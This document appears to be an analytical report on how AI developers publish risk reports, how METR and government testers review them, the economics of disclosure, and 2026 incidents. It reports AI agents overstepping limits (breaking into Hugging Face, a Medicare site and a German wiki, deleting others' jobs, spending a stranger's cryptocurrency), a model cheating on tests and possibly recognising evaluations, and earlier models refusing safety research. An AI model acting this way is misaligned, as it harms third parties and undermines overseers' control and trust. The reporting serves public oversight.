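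OpenAI's equivalent is the safeguards report. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, staff must list the ways a model could cause severe harm, match each to safeguards, give evidence that they work and assess the remaining risk. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the result and advises the company's leaders, who can overrule it. OpenAI publishes its test results, its reasons for release and some information about safeguards, usually in the system card, and may summarise or redact them.

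Both documents contain the main parts of a safety case, and both companies prepare them before release, when an unfavourable finding can still prevent it. Anthropic publishes much more of its argument, but its 186-page August report appeared about two months after the public release of Claude Fable 5. The system cards Anthropic publishes at release contain shorter assessments.

Publishing the argument lets outsiders disagree with it in detail. METR, for example, concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that the section on automated research in the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Outsiders cannot assess Google DeepMind's or OpenAI's arguments in the same detail from a summary.

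### Version 3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic started publishing regular risk reports under version 3.0 of its policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The same version weakened the company's best-known promise, which was to pause if a model reached a predefined capability threshold before the matching safeguards were ready. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original text, which "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that situation.

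Anthropic no longer promises to stop work on a potentially dangerous model if a competitor has already released a similar one, according to City AM's *Anthropic ditches AI safety policy to keep up with OpenAI*. The company instead publishes risk reports, recommendations for the whole industry and a Frontier Safety Roadmap with dated goals.

Anthropic's stated reasons were mostly political and commercial. Governments had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth, there were still no federal safety rules, and a company that kept rigidly to the old policy might fall behind less careful rivals.

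Anthropic also faced a technical difficulty. Two weeks before the change, it wrote in its policy's update log (Anthropic, 2026) that it could no longer confidently rule out, without more subjective judgement than it would like, that its models had crossed the threshold for automated AI research. It had already promised to write sabotage risk reports for all its future frontier models, whether or not they crossed the threshold. A promise to stop at a threshold is hard to apply if nobody can measure whether a model has crossed it, but a report that argues the case at least puts the uncertainty in writing.

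The critics' main concern is trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi complains that the company now decides by producing arguments it finds reasonable, with no hard barrier to release, although he credits it for admitting this openly. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalls more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees described the policy as binding. The post itself, a personal defence of the change by someone at the company, says that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if its competitors made none. It accepts that people easily got a different impression and that Anthropic was responsible for it.

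Later changes to the thresholds support the critics. In May 2026 Anthropic revised its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons to one it believes tracks the threat more closely. The Next Web reports that the old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" an attacker, while the new one requires AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. In August Anthropic stated that its models might give some attackers significant help but did not meet the new threshold. The new threshold may well be better, but a company that changes a threshold just as its models approach it gives outsiders little reason to rely on the next one. The holder of a British nuclear licence could not rewrite its own licence conditions in this way.

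The change also had benefits. The February and August reports contain far more bad news about Anthropic than its earlier policy produced, including the contractor gap and the training fault. Readers can also check the roadmap against events. One goal was to build an internal method that could defeat the company's biological and chemical filters at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early, by its own assessment.

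Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company halted the general release of new advanced models in November so that safety and security measures could keep up. Anthropic's old policy might have required something similar, but the company can now choose when to start and end a pause.

### Two attempts to score the companies

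The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on what competitors do.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Lily Stelling and colleagues, 2025) graded twelve frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. In the December 2025 version, scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52%. Almost all the frameworks lacked a numerical limit on tolerable risk, a capability threshold for pausing development and a systematic search for unknown risks.

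These percentages measure what the companies wrote down in 2025, not whether they followed their frameworks or how careful they were in practice. Several of the companies have since rewritten their frameworks.

The AI Safety Index assesses companies' conduct as well as their documents. For the summer 2026 edition, seven experts graded nine companies in six areas, using evidence on 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with 2.66 on a scale where an A is 4.0. OpenAI scored 2.28, Google DeepMind 2.01 and Meta 1.32, while xAI, DeepSeek and the French company Mistral all failed. For safety frameworks alone, the grades ranged from B- for Anthropic to F for DeepSeek and Mistral.

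The companies' ranking is probably more reliable than their exact grades. OpenAI dropped from C+ to C, but missed a C+ by only 0.02. The institute averages the experts' marks and keeps the individual marks confidential, so readers can't see how much the experts disagreed. Four of the nine companies didn't answer its survey, so they may have lost marks for practices they never described.

The institute also campaigns on the subject it grades. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports that the institute criticised Anthropic in November 2026 for racing towards AI that can build itself. Its index still placed Anthropic first, so any bias against the company can't have been very strong.

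### Models used only inside the company

Developers normally publish a system card when they release a model, so a model kept inside the company may not get one. Anthropic's November pause applied to general release and did not by itself stop the company from training stronger models or giving them to its own staff.

Anthropic was already using Model 2 internally by 15 July 2026, the cut-off date for its August risk report, but outsiders did not read about it until a month later. In an internal test based on research problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved, Model 2 found the root cause in 62.8% of cases, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. The company believes that a model able to replace its research staff would score about 85%.

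Model 2 had not been through the full set of tests that Anthropic runs before a public release. The company reviewed it before wide internal use, but thezvi describes this review as much shorter and based mostly on discussions among senior people. Much of the evidence came from earlier versions of the model. Anthropic did sensibly start with a limited trial in parts of the company with better controls.

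The August report also describes an incident involving internal use. An employee whose AI use was not monitored gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, and old instructions allowed them to act without asking permission. Staff noticed only because the agent had deleted other people's computing jobs, apparently by accident. A system card would probably not have revealed this risk, because it arose from the permissions and monitoring around the model.

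Other developers disclose less about this stage. The Future of Life Institute urged OpenAI to assess the risks of internal deployment before broad use inside the company. It credited Google DeepMind with adding internal deployment to its framework. In a list of criticisms in thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the campaigner Nathan Calvin objects that the compliance framework Anthropic wrote alongside its scaling policy sets no binding requirements for internal deployments.

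To judge an internal deployment, a reader would need to know roughly how capable the model is, how many staff and agents use it, what they can change without human approval, and what share of their activity the company monitors. Anthropic discloses some of this every few months. A model that helps build its successor could do much of that work between two reports, so a short notice when wide internal use begins would be more useful than a longer report six months later.

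## How outside reviewers check published risk reports

Anthropic writes its own risk reports, holds the evidence behind them and chooses what to redact. Readers can look for gaps in the reasoning, but they can't tell whether the company has described a test fairly or left out an awkward result. An independent evaluator can read the unredacted text in confidence and then publish its opinion. METR, a non-profit, has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports in this way.

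### What a reviewer asks for

On 20 August 2025, Anthropic gave a small METR team a draft of its pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes the review process in unusual detail. The team received the unredacted text, the planned redactions, a critique by an internal Anthropic team, and sample data from earlier tests, and could ask Anthropic's staff questions in a shared Slack channel.

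METR then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions that its assessment relied on but that it couldn't test from outside. Anthropic had to say, for example, whether it had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a dangerous ability, whether anyone had seen the model deliberately underperform, and whether the model's written reasoning might be misleading. METR asked the company to let employees read the answers. It also wanted to interview staff who had not seen them, to check for misstatements. It completed only one such interview before publication and found no substantial inconsistencies.

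One of METR's questions led Anthropic to find a mistake that readers of the public version of its report could not have discovered. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, the company looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of the report.

METR had to accept other answers without verifying them, such as Anthropic's estimates of how much the effective computing power behind its models had grown. Because nearly all the evidence comes from the company under review, this kind of review is better at catching honest mistakes than deception.

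For each main claim, METR judged separately whether Anthropic had supplied enough information, whether the reasoning was sound, and whether METR agreed. It can therefore accept a conclusion but reject the argument for it. METR also graded each problem by severity. A significant issue casts real doubt on a claim, and a critical one would probably change the report's conclusion. The published review lists 9 minor and 3 significant issues, down from 17 and 6 in an earlier draft, mainly because Anthropic had fixed many of the others.

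METR judged the redactions on their scope, Anthropic's stated reasons, the balance between secrecy and the public interest, and whether they affected any of METR's disagreements. The redactions were small and mostly concerned training methods and differences between models. METR thought they were reasonable and confirmed that Anthropic had marked each one in the public text.

Such a check covers only what the company wrote down and then removed. In 2026, Anthropic privately gave METR information that never appeared in the report under review, and METR did not assess whether the report should have included it.

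### Three reviews compared

| Review | METR's view of the conclusion | Main objections | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025: sabotage by Opus 4 and 4.1 | Agreed that the risk was very low | Opus 4 might act on bad goals by "instinct", without writing out its reasoning | Anthropic corrected its account of training pressure and addressed many other points |
| March 2026: sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Agreed that the risk was "very low but not negligible" | The model may recognise tests; little evidence on the limits of its abilities | Anthropic's revision removed two significant and six minor issues |
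| May 2026: automated research | Agreed, but only because of evidence from outside the report | A weak staff survey; no account of a large speed-up before full automation | METR reviewed the expected changes in a second document |

METR asked more than two dozen questions about the Opus 4.6 report and sent Anthropic a draft review on 25 February 2026. Anthropic returned a revised report six days later. METR published reviews of both versions and recommended that readers use the review of the original. This is a sensible precaution, because if METR had reviewed only the corrected text, readers would have given Anthropic credit for work that METR had prompted.

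The revision improved the argument. In the first version of its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR objected that Anthropic had traced hidden goals mainly to reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns by trial and reward, when they could also arise earlier in training. In the second version, METR dropped this objection and moved from "mostly agree" to "agree" on the claim that training gave little reason to expect dangerous goals.

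METR remained "uncertain" about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from Anthropic's tests. It expected the model to recognise many test scenarios as artificial. It also knew of misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, which made it suspect there was more. In METR's own tests of how long a task the model could complete, Opus 4.6 cheated in 19 runs and its predecessor in five, although METR checked the two models differently.

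Anthropic also admitted privately that an experiment testing whether Opus 4.6 could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed had methodological faults. The model had probably done worse than the company reported. This was mildly reassuring about the model, but the faults made METR slightly more inclined to expect undiscovered errors in the other experiments.

The May review was much harsher. Anthropic had relied on a survey of its staff to argue that its models could not automate research. METR objected to the small sample, the wording and the coarse answer options, and noted its earlier research showing that people answer such questions unreliably. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic on this evidence alone, but it still agreed that the risk was very low because of its own later tests and the absence of any public report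 of automated research.

A regulator deciding before release would not have had that later evidence, so it would have had good reason to send the section back. METR also wrote that it would have been less confident in the March conclusion if Opus 4.6 had not already been public for weeks without a major incident.

METR's detailed ratings were lower in its second review than in its first. In October 2025 it agreed with Anthropic about all nine routes to disaster in the pilot report. The following March it fully agreed about five of eight and mostly agreed about the other three. Its overall verdict hardly changed, but the argument for that verdict weakened as the models became more capable.

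Outside reviewers can test a developer's safeguards as well as read its risk report, since reading alone cannot establish whether the safeguards work as described. According to METR's *Updates*, its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring in March 2026, and later did the same at OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They found new vulnerabilities at both companies.

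### Employee-level access and the right to publish

Until the autumn of 2026, Anthropic kept considerable control over what METR could publish. During the March review, Anthropic could veto publication, which METR accepted for a pilot but wanted to end. In practice, METR reworded only one minor point to protect confidential information.

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". But *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters report in The Indian Express, cites two people who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control on 5 October. Three days later, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed. Anthropic disputed that this account described all its discussions.

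The companies worried that evaluators working inside their offices would take secrets to rivals. One proposal was to have company staff watch the evaluators work. Another was to bar an evaluator embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. Both might protect trade secrets, but the first could discourage employees from speaking frankly, and the second would make it harder for reviewers to compare companies.

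On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR researchers had company laptops, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk staff. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* lists the exceptions as customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models. Anthropic is setting up three tiers of access:

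| Tier | Access | Control over publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First, including SecureBio | Narrow investigations | Anthropic must approve |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can require redactions |
| Third, only METR so far | Similar to an employee's | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories |

METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted text. Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). But a bank cannot choose its examiners or decide which records they may see.

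SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, after a pilot review of the previous one. Anthropic says it may widen SecureBio's access and publication rights after this review. Some control by Anthropic over what SecureBio publishes is easier to justify here because a careless sentence could help someone make a weapon, but a right to redact would address that danger without a veto over the whole review.

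A specialist who checks only the chapter's reasoning might also never learn about omissions, such as the unfiltered contractor platforms missing from the February report. A reviewer who can search internal systems and talk to the people who run them is more likely to find them.

### METR's report on Anthropic's pace of progress

METR's most important finding about Anthropic so far concerns how fast the company is improving its models. If AI speeds up AI research, dangerous abilities could arrive before the safeguards for them are ready. METR's staff studied this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They used data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed researchers.

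They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Across that range, a year's work now brings as much progress as between about 16 months and three years of work did before.

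METR based its estimate partly on Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic had published a figure of 1.7 in the system card for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR's figure was higher because it included unreleased models, which The Indian Express's *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* identifies by the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Outsiders who studied only the public models would have had trouble seeing the acceleration.

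METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though with great uncertainty. It gave little weight to informal polls in which staff estimated that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive, because speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by as much. The benchmark index may also exaggerate real improvement, because it measures tasks that are easy to check.

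Readers can't check much of this. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. METR conceded that the public would have to trust its judgement more than is ideal. METR's team disagreed about some of the evidence, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, so another competent reviewer might have reached a different conclusion.

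The redactions matter most for the forecast. METR saw no major obstacle that would stop Anthropic's models from continuing to improve over the next 12 months, but said that it wasn't confident and that its understanding of the possible obstacles had changed several times. thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of those obstacles. Outside economists and engineers therefore can't check it for mistakes.

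Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees its scaling policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would increase the risk METR was worried about. This argument is serious, but it applies best to technical methods, and the company that benefits from the secrecy also decides how much to keep secret.

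METR published a table showing which key pieces of evidence it could and couldn't discuss, according to the German translation in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*. The table at least lets readers know which parts of the argument they are taking on trust.

On the same day, 5 November, METR published a review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's August risk report. METR had compared the public version with a private one and other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Redactions limited how precisely METR could describe the acceleration, so the public got only a rough idea of how much the report had understated it. METR had already reviewed the misalignment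 section on 20 October.

McCandlish said that the work on acceleration began well before the embedded arrangement and was separate from it, so that work is only an indirect test of the October terms. It does show that METR could publish an unwelcome conclusion. The new terms allow redactions only in predefined categories, which could make the next report easier to check. But much of the evidence about acceleration concerns computing power and training, which Anthropic still treats as commercially sensitive.

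Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' report alongside Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and thought that the company had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". METR can draw attention to a crossed threshold, but only Anthropic can act on it. McCandlish promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis, including where it stood against the policy.

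### Government testers and other developers

Government testers mostly examine the models themselves, not the developer's written argument. Britain's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce, were set up to test models by agreement with developers, without the power to block a release. They can draw on secret knowledge about weapons and cyberattacks that a non-profit lacks. In late 2024 the two institutes (CAISI then had a different name) jointly tested a new version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release and published the results.

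Outside reviewers' findings can lead to quick fixes. OpenAI reported in 2025 that CAISI had found two previously unknown security flaws in its ChatGPT agent, and that the company had fixed them within one business day. CAISI has also tested DeepSeek's models without needing the company's consent, because anyone can download them. It would need consent to test a model that Anthropic or OpenAI keeps on its own computers.

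A risk report can also draw on government tests. AISI had found that earlier Claude models often refused to help with AI safety research, and Anthropic wrote in its report on Opus 4.6 that this problem had improved significantly. METR wanted to know why, since a change in behaviour is weak evidence of safety if nobody understands the cause. Anthropic explained privately and METR withdrew its objection, but the public has never seen the explanation.

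Other developers have allowed some outside review. In February and March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a METR pilot on the risks of AI agents used inside their companies. Each gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR stated that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. This is a better result than METR got from Anthropic in November, perhaps because the pilot asked less about how the companies train their models.

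OpenAI has also promised to bring in embedded evaluators, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access*. OpenAI says it doesn't seek approval over the full text of their reports and that evaluators may disclose whether it made major redactions. In an earlier case, outside researchers prepared a report on an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI changed the report's structure, tone and emphasis, according to РБК-Україна's *Контроль замість безпеки*, a Ukrainian summary of Reuters' reporting. The researchers said their main findings had not changed, but busy readers may take away little beyond the tone and emphasis.

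### Objections and proposed remedies

Six people can't examine everything a company of Anthropic's size does. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. He wants Anthropic to add evaluators as its models become more capable. Few people understand frontier models well enough to challenge their developers, and the developers want to hire them too. Money may be less of a limit, since METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

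The company also controls access. The day before Anthropic's announcement, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, publish assessments promptly and disclose any limits on access or redactions. Private interviews would address the weakness of the 2025 review, in which METR spoke to only one employee. Disclosing limits lets readers discount a favourable review if the company withheld important evidence, but it can't force the company to open its records. A law that licensed evaluators and gave them rights of access would go further.

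A developer could also look for a lenient evaluator, or drop one that criticised it. METR accepts no payment for its work, though developers give it free use of their models. The commercial incentives are stronger for Faculty, a specialist AI business that Anthropic chose in September as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty belongs to Accenture, which announced a partnership with Anthropic in December 2025 to sell services built on Claude. Anthropic says that evaluators of frontier models should be financially and operationally independent of the company they assess, and OpenAI wants them to disclose conflicts of interest, but a company could follow both rules and still choose the evaluator it expects to be most lenient.

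More than 200 researchers have signed an open letter calling for fully independent reviews, broad access to models and protection for evaluators against retaliation. The White House accord of September 2026 provides for outside evaluations but doesn't specify how to carry them out. A public body that assigned evaluators, or at least approved a list of them, would remove much of the evaluators' incentive to be lenient, but it would need enough expertise to choose them well.

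Most of METR's reviews came too late to affect a release. Opus 4 had been on sale for five months when METR published its first review. METR does test some models before release, including Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but a short test doesn't replace a review of the company's whole argument. Embedded evaluators could start that review during training, and a developer could promise not to release a model until they had finished. This would take time, and it still wouldn't cover a model that the company's own staff were already using.

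## What a developer gains and loses by publishing

Anthropic voluntarily opened its records to METR, which then told the public that the company had understated how fast its research was accelerating. A company might accept such embarrassment if it expects people to think even worse of it for staying silent. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom explained the reasoning in separate papers in 1981. If sellers can prove the quality of their products at no cost, the best seller will. Buyers then think less of everyone who stays silent, so the next best seller also discloses, and this continues until only the worst seller has nothing to gain from disclosing.

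### A worked example of silence as bad news

Suppose developers' safety scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each developer knows its own score and earns an amount equal to the score the public believes it has. Publishing proves the score but costs 20 in staff time, testing and lost secrets.

If nobody publishes, the public assumes that every developer is average and gives each one 50. A developer with a score of 90 would earn 90 − 20 = 70 by publishing, so it publishes, as does everyone else above 70. The silent developers now average only 35, which makes publishing worthwhile for anyone above 55. The cut-off keeps falling until it reaches a score *t* at which a developer earns the same either way:

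*t* − 20 = *t*/2, so *t* = 40

Developers scoring below 40 stay silent, and the public correctly assumes that they average 20. A developer with a score of 30 would earn only 10 by publishing, compared with 20 by staying silent. If publishing cost nothing, the cut-off would fall to zero, and if it cost 50 or more, nobody would publish.

Many developers in this example publish only to defend themselves. A developer with a score of 60 ends up with 40 after publishing, but would have had 50 if nobody had published. Only developers with scores above 70 end up better off. A law that made everyone publish would change the behaviour of those with scores below 40, who are the ones the public most needs to know about.

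### Why silence is harder to read in AI

The model assumes that every developer knows its score, but some may never have run the tests. Suppose that half of all developers haven't, and that the public can't tell which. For every 100 untested developers, whose average is 50, there are 100 tested ones, of whom *t* stay silent with an average of *t*/2. The cut-off is now where:

*t* − 20 = (100 × 50 + *t* × *t*/2) / (100 + *t*), so *t* ≈ 63

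Tested developers with scores between 40 and 63 can now withhold them and be mistaken for untested developers. Managers also have less reason to test, since a company can't be blamed for hiding results it never had.

Readers must also be able to check what a developer publishes. METR needed private data and dozens of answers from Anthropic's staff to assess a single risk report. If ordinary readers can't tell a sound report from a poor one, a careless developer can publish a reassuring document too, and a careful developer gains little from the effort.

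A report can also be true but selective. When OpenAI published its first six reports of misbehaving models in September 2026, it said they did not cover every known case or show how often such behaviour occurs, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. The warning was fair, but these limits mean nobody can derive even a rough score from the reports.

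Finally, the public may not be sceptical enough of a developer that stays silent. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested reactions to silence with a game in which a sender chose whether to reveal private information to a receiver. Senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many receivers were not sceptical enough about silence unless they got repeated feedback, and senders, on average, predicted receivers' reactions correctly. People who read AI safety documents get very little such feedback, because a severe accident may come years later or never.

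In the worked example, if half the public kept rating every silent developer at 50, the cut-off would rise from 40 to 60. A column on the economics site VoxEU concludes that policymakers should help customers understand "the sound of silence". The AI Safety Index helps a little by giving an F to DeepSeek, which has no published safety framework, but most people choosing a chatbot have probably never seen the index.

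### Recruits, customers and the "race to the top"

Anthropic's chief executive expects openness to change other companies as well as his own, an effect he calls a "race to the top" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). A developer publishes its safety techniques so that others can adopt them, attracts talented people who push rivals to match its practices, and publishes risk analyses that help society oversee the industry. He stresses that he doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before someone else builds unsafe AI.

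Amodei's evidence comes mainly from recruitment. He writes that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. This is plausible, since the few people who can build frontier models have a lot of bargaining power. But it is his own account, and he hears mostly from people who joined. A company that attracts staff who worry about catastrophe may also lose them because of that worry. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) reports that an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026 and warned that frontier developers were "gambling with our lives".

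The evidence on customers is weaker. Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025) reports Amodei's argument that businesses want models they can easily control and understand. That may be true, but a customer can value a dependable model without reading its system card. Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) found that most of Anthropic's revenue came from selling access to its models, often to companies that build them into their own products, and predicted that the company's success would depend on the strength of its technology. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* attributes the slowdown in growth in the third quarter of 2026 to unpopular models, a strong rival from OpenAI and customers' problems with data retention, none of which has much to do with how openly Anthropic writes about risk.

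Anthropic has had some influence on rules. It committed to embedded evaluators before other developers did, and the White House accord then recommended similar steps across the industry. OpenAI has since promised to bring in embedded evaluators too. This is probably the best recent example of a race to the top, although by then the summer's hacking incidents had put every large developer under pressure to accept outside scrutiny.

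Easy practices seem to spread more widely than demanding ones. Anthropic published the first safety framework in 2023, and at least eleven other developers have since written one. But Anthropic and its main rivals have all weakened their promises to pause. Amodei also concedes that a leading company has more influence on others but speeds up the whole field. That drawback is more serious now than when he founded Anthropic, because of the acceleration METR found there.

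### What publishing costs

The most obvious drawback of publishing is that it can reveal trade secrets, which Anthropic cited when it redacted METR's report on its pace of progress. Some of the other drawbacks are harder to avoid by redaction.

Publishing can help attackers even when the developer describes somebody else's system. In September 2026 OpenAI told the Australian government that one of OpenAI's agents had found a way into a public website. Officials took five days to confirm the weakness. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that government staff worried OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. An early announcement could have sent other hackers to the same site.

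A published admission may also become evidence in court. If Calder reports that its monitoring misses a certain kind of attack, and such an attack later hurts someone, the victim's lawyers can show that Calder knew about it. Staying silent would only partly protect Calder, because a court can order a company to hand over internal documents, and a jury may judge the company more harshly for hiding a danger.

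Publishing can also bring a careful developer bad headlines. A developer that searches its records thoroughly will find more misbehaviour than one that barely looks, so if both publish what they find, the careful one will look more dangerous. Most readers will notice the number of incidents but not how thoroughly each developer searched.

Safety work itself causes some of the delay, though a public promise makes that work harder to skip. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had put off its share sale to address safety concerns. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Outsiders would struggle to estimate either company's loss.

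A developer's restraint may not protect it from another developer's accident. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic warning investors that a serious incident involving any frontier model could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation, even if Anthropic's own models had caused no harm. Careful developers therefore have a reason to want binding rules for everyone, which also gives their critics a reason to distrust them.

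### Is risk disclosure just marketing?

When a company calls its product dangerous, it also implies that the product is powerful. The State of AI, a news site, argued in September 2026 that talk of extinction had long had few downsides for Anthropic and had worked as "product differentiation". Critics also accuse the company of wanting rules that its rivals can't afford. Big Technology reports that some people in Silicon Valley see Amodei as a "doomer" who hopes to slow AI progress, shape it to his liking and shut out the competition.

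The second charge has some basis in economics. A 186-page risk report costs roughly the same to write whether a company has a hundred customers or a million, so a law requiring one would burden a small firm more. But a requirement limited to the few companies that train the most capable models would fall on Anthropic's largest rivals, who can easily pay for it, and exempt most start-ups. Amodei's proposals would also bind Anthropic. They include limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as showing that its business plan depends heavily on such improvement.

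Anthropic has published both general warnings about AI and specific admissions of its own mistakes. A company that only wanted publicity would publish many warnings that AI might destroy humanity, because they don't reveal any particular mistake by the company. It would publish few admissions like Anthropic's that its biological filters were off for about 50,000 contractors, which seems unlikely to attract customers.

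Some of its staff also appear to mean what they say. Semafor reports that after the researcher's resignation in September, a colleague put the chance of human extinction from AI above 10%. But people can sincerely believe in a danger and still profit from talking about it, so their sincerity doesn't prove that the company's proposals are good. The proposals deserve the same scrutiny as those from anyone else with money at stake.

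### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face during cybersecurity tests. According to OpenAI, the models were running with reduced safeguards. They communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited weaknesses in shared infrastructure to reach the internet, and got into other organisations' systems. OpenAI says it told the public the day after it started working with Hugging Face on the problem, and it later published a full technical report.

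OpenAI was less forthcoming about a German wiki that its agents had taken over in the spring, and confirmed the episode only after Reuters reported it in September. Employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks but that executives had pressed them to keep quiet, according to Fortune (2026), while OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured anyone. According to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company's explanation was that the wiki case resembled behaviour it had already described and that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such incidents.

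About ten days later, OpenAI published a reporting framework. *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* (Kobie, 2026) reports that any employee can now flag a case and that technical staff decide whether to publish it. OpenAI gives priority to cases that reveal a new mechanism or challenge an assumption about safety, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026). That makes sense for researchers, but a regulator might care just as much about an old fault that keeps recurring.

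By mid-October OpenAI's page listed 19 incidents. In one, a model searching for hospital figures bypassed a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of data, after its reasoning had repeatedly included the question of whether this was ethical. In another, a model spent money from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that most of the 19 happened in May or June and that OpenAI found or disclosed them months later.

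Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four break-ins by its own models. In its September assessment, the company blamed the models' internet access on a configuration mistake and said the models had been told they were in a simulation. It judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted signs that the systems were real, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done.

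The delays varied a good deal:

| Incident | When it happened | When the company found it | How others learned of it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI: German wiki | Spring | Not public, but weeks before September | Reuters report in early September |
| OpenAI: Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | Email to the agency on 10 September |
| OpenAI: cryptocurrency wallet | 26 June | September | OpenAI's page in mid-October |
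| Anthropic: earliest of the four | April | Late July | Anthropic's disclosure on 30 July |

### How governments responded

The Medicare breach had the clearest political consequences. OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then broke into a Medicare statistics site run by another, Services Australia. It retrieved aggregate statistics and internal file names, but OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patients' records.

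OpenAI's staff found the breach during a review of billions of training and test runs. They had documented it by 12 August but didn't tell Services Australia for another 29 days, when they emailed an inbox for tips from the public. Nobody at the agency noticed the email for almost 36 hours. The news took nine days to reach the prime minister's office. OpenAI said the delay between discovery and notification was due to checking the facts.

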